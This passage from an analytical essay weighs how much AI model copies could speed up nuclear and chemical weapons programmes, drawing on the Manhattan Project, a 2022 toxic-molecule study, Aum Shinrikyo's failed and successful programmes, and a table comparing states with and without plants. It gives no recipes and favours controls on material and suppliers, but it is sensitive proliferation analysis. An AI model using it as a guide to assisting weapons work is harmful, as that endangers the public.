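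Ability matters more. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, the experiment's editor, James Frank, suggested that they couldn't, because these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A model that could match them might therefore let a country without such physicists do work it otherwise couldn't, even if it saved little time for a country that already had them.

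### Why a list of toxic molecules is not a weapon

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describes a 2022 study in which researchers altered a drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be very toxic. Nobody had tested these predictions in a laboratory. To turn one of the molecules into a weapon, somebody would have to find a way to make it, obtain the ingredients, produce enough of it without poisoning the staff, keep it from breaking down and deliver it.

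Governments have also known about extremely poisonous chemicals for more than a century, so a longer list of candidates would rarely speed up a weapons programme.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known private group to have tried to develop several kinds of weapon. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes, as Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reports in *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) that most officials and experts its staff interviewed put the cult's worldwide membership at 40,000 to 60,000, mostly in Russia.

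Aum's nuclear programme achieved almost nothing. The group bought land in Australia to look for uranium and had contacts in Russia, but never obtained material for a bomb. Its biological programme, which began in 1990, also failed. But its chemical programme made the nerve agent sarin, which Aum released on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 12 people and injuring thousands.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study based on interviews with former members of Aum Shinrikyo, thought chemical weapons were more accessible to the cult than biological ones. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says trained chemists can work from written instructions, whereas growing bacteria takes practical experience. If he is right, AI advice could help a group more with chemistry than with biology. But Aum already had technically trained members,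 and many of its problems had nothing to do with missing instructions.

Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame the difficulties of Aum Shinrikyo's nuclear and chemical programmes on fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and erratic leadership. Members researched earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. According to Bleek, they tested one biological product on mice, saw no effect, and sprayed it around Tokyo anyway. One competent adviser could have told them that the product didn't work, and even a thousand advisers would have added little if the leaders ignored them.

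The need for secrecy also delayed the cult. In late 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid, so it dismantled its chemical and biological facilities and didn't restart serious biological work until 1992. AI copies could have continued planning during the break but couldn't have kept the facilities open.

### What copies could still speed up

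Simulation is the part of nuclear weapons work that AI copies could most easily divide among themselves. But Wellerstein points out that the United States and the Soviet Union gained confidence in their weapons from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their calculations. Countries with those test records can therefore make much better use of extra copies than a country that has never tested a weapon.

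Copies could also help engineers design plants, plan construction and find faults. This could save more calendar time than faster weapon design, because building the plants usually determines how long the whole program takes. Wellerstein shows in *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013) that nearly three-quarters of the project's budget went on setting up plants and equipment rather than running them. Most of the time saved would come from avoiding mistakes that force workers to rebuild something.

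Procurement involves a lot of paperwork that AI instances could divide among themselves. But one missing part can delay a whole plant, and each attempt to buy controlled equipment may alert the authorities. Governments can also use AI to look for suspicious patterns in trade records.

The OPCW advisers are more concerned about changes in how chemists work. They note that AI agents can pursue several approaches in parallel for long periods, and that automated laboratories reduce the need for tacit knowledge. If a customer can send a design to a remote laboratory, monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture". The advisers recommend encouraging suppliers of these services to check their customers, and using AI to find gaps in the treaty's control lists before anyone exploits them. They don't estimate how much time an illegal programme would save. Most automated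 laboratories are still in advanced research centres.

### A state with plants and a group without them

Suppose two states each need three years of design work and one year to build and test a new nuclear weapon. One already has material and plants. The other needs six years to build plants and produce material, and can do the design work during that time.

| | State with material and plants | State with neither |
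|---|---|---|
| No AI copies | 4 years | 7 years |
| Copies make design instant | 1 year | 7 years |
| Copies also save a year on the plants | 1 year | 6 years |

The first state could go up to four times as fast. The second gains nothing from faster design, and goes only about 1.2 times as fast if AI copies also help with its plants. The first state's real gains would be smaller, because some design work requires experiments. It may also already have nuclear weapons, in which case faster design would give it an improved weapon sooner, not its first one.

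The difference is probably smaller for chemical weapons. A state with a chemical industry already has equipment and experienced staff, so planning could be a larger share of its remaining work. Good advice might let a small group attempt more, but the group would still have to obtain ingredients and do dangerous work in secret.

A group with no nuclear material and no plants to make it can't finish a nuclear weapon, however many AI copies it runs. If it stole or bought enough material, it would skip the slowest part of the work, and help with design would matter much more. Guarding existing stocks of uranium and plutonium therefore remains useful even if AI makes weapon design much easier.
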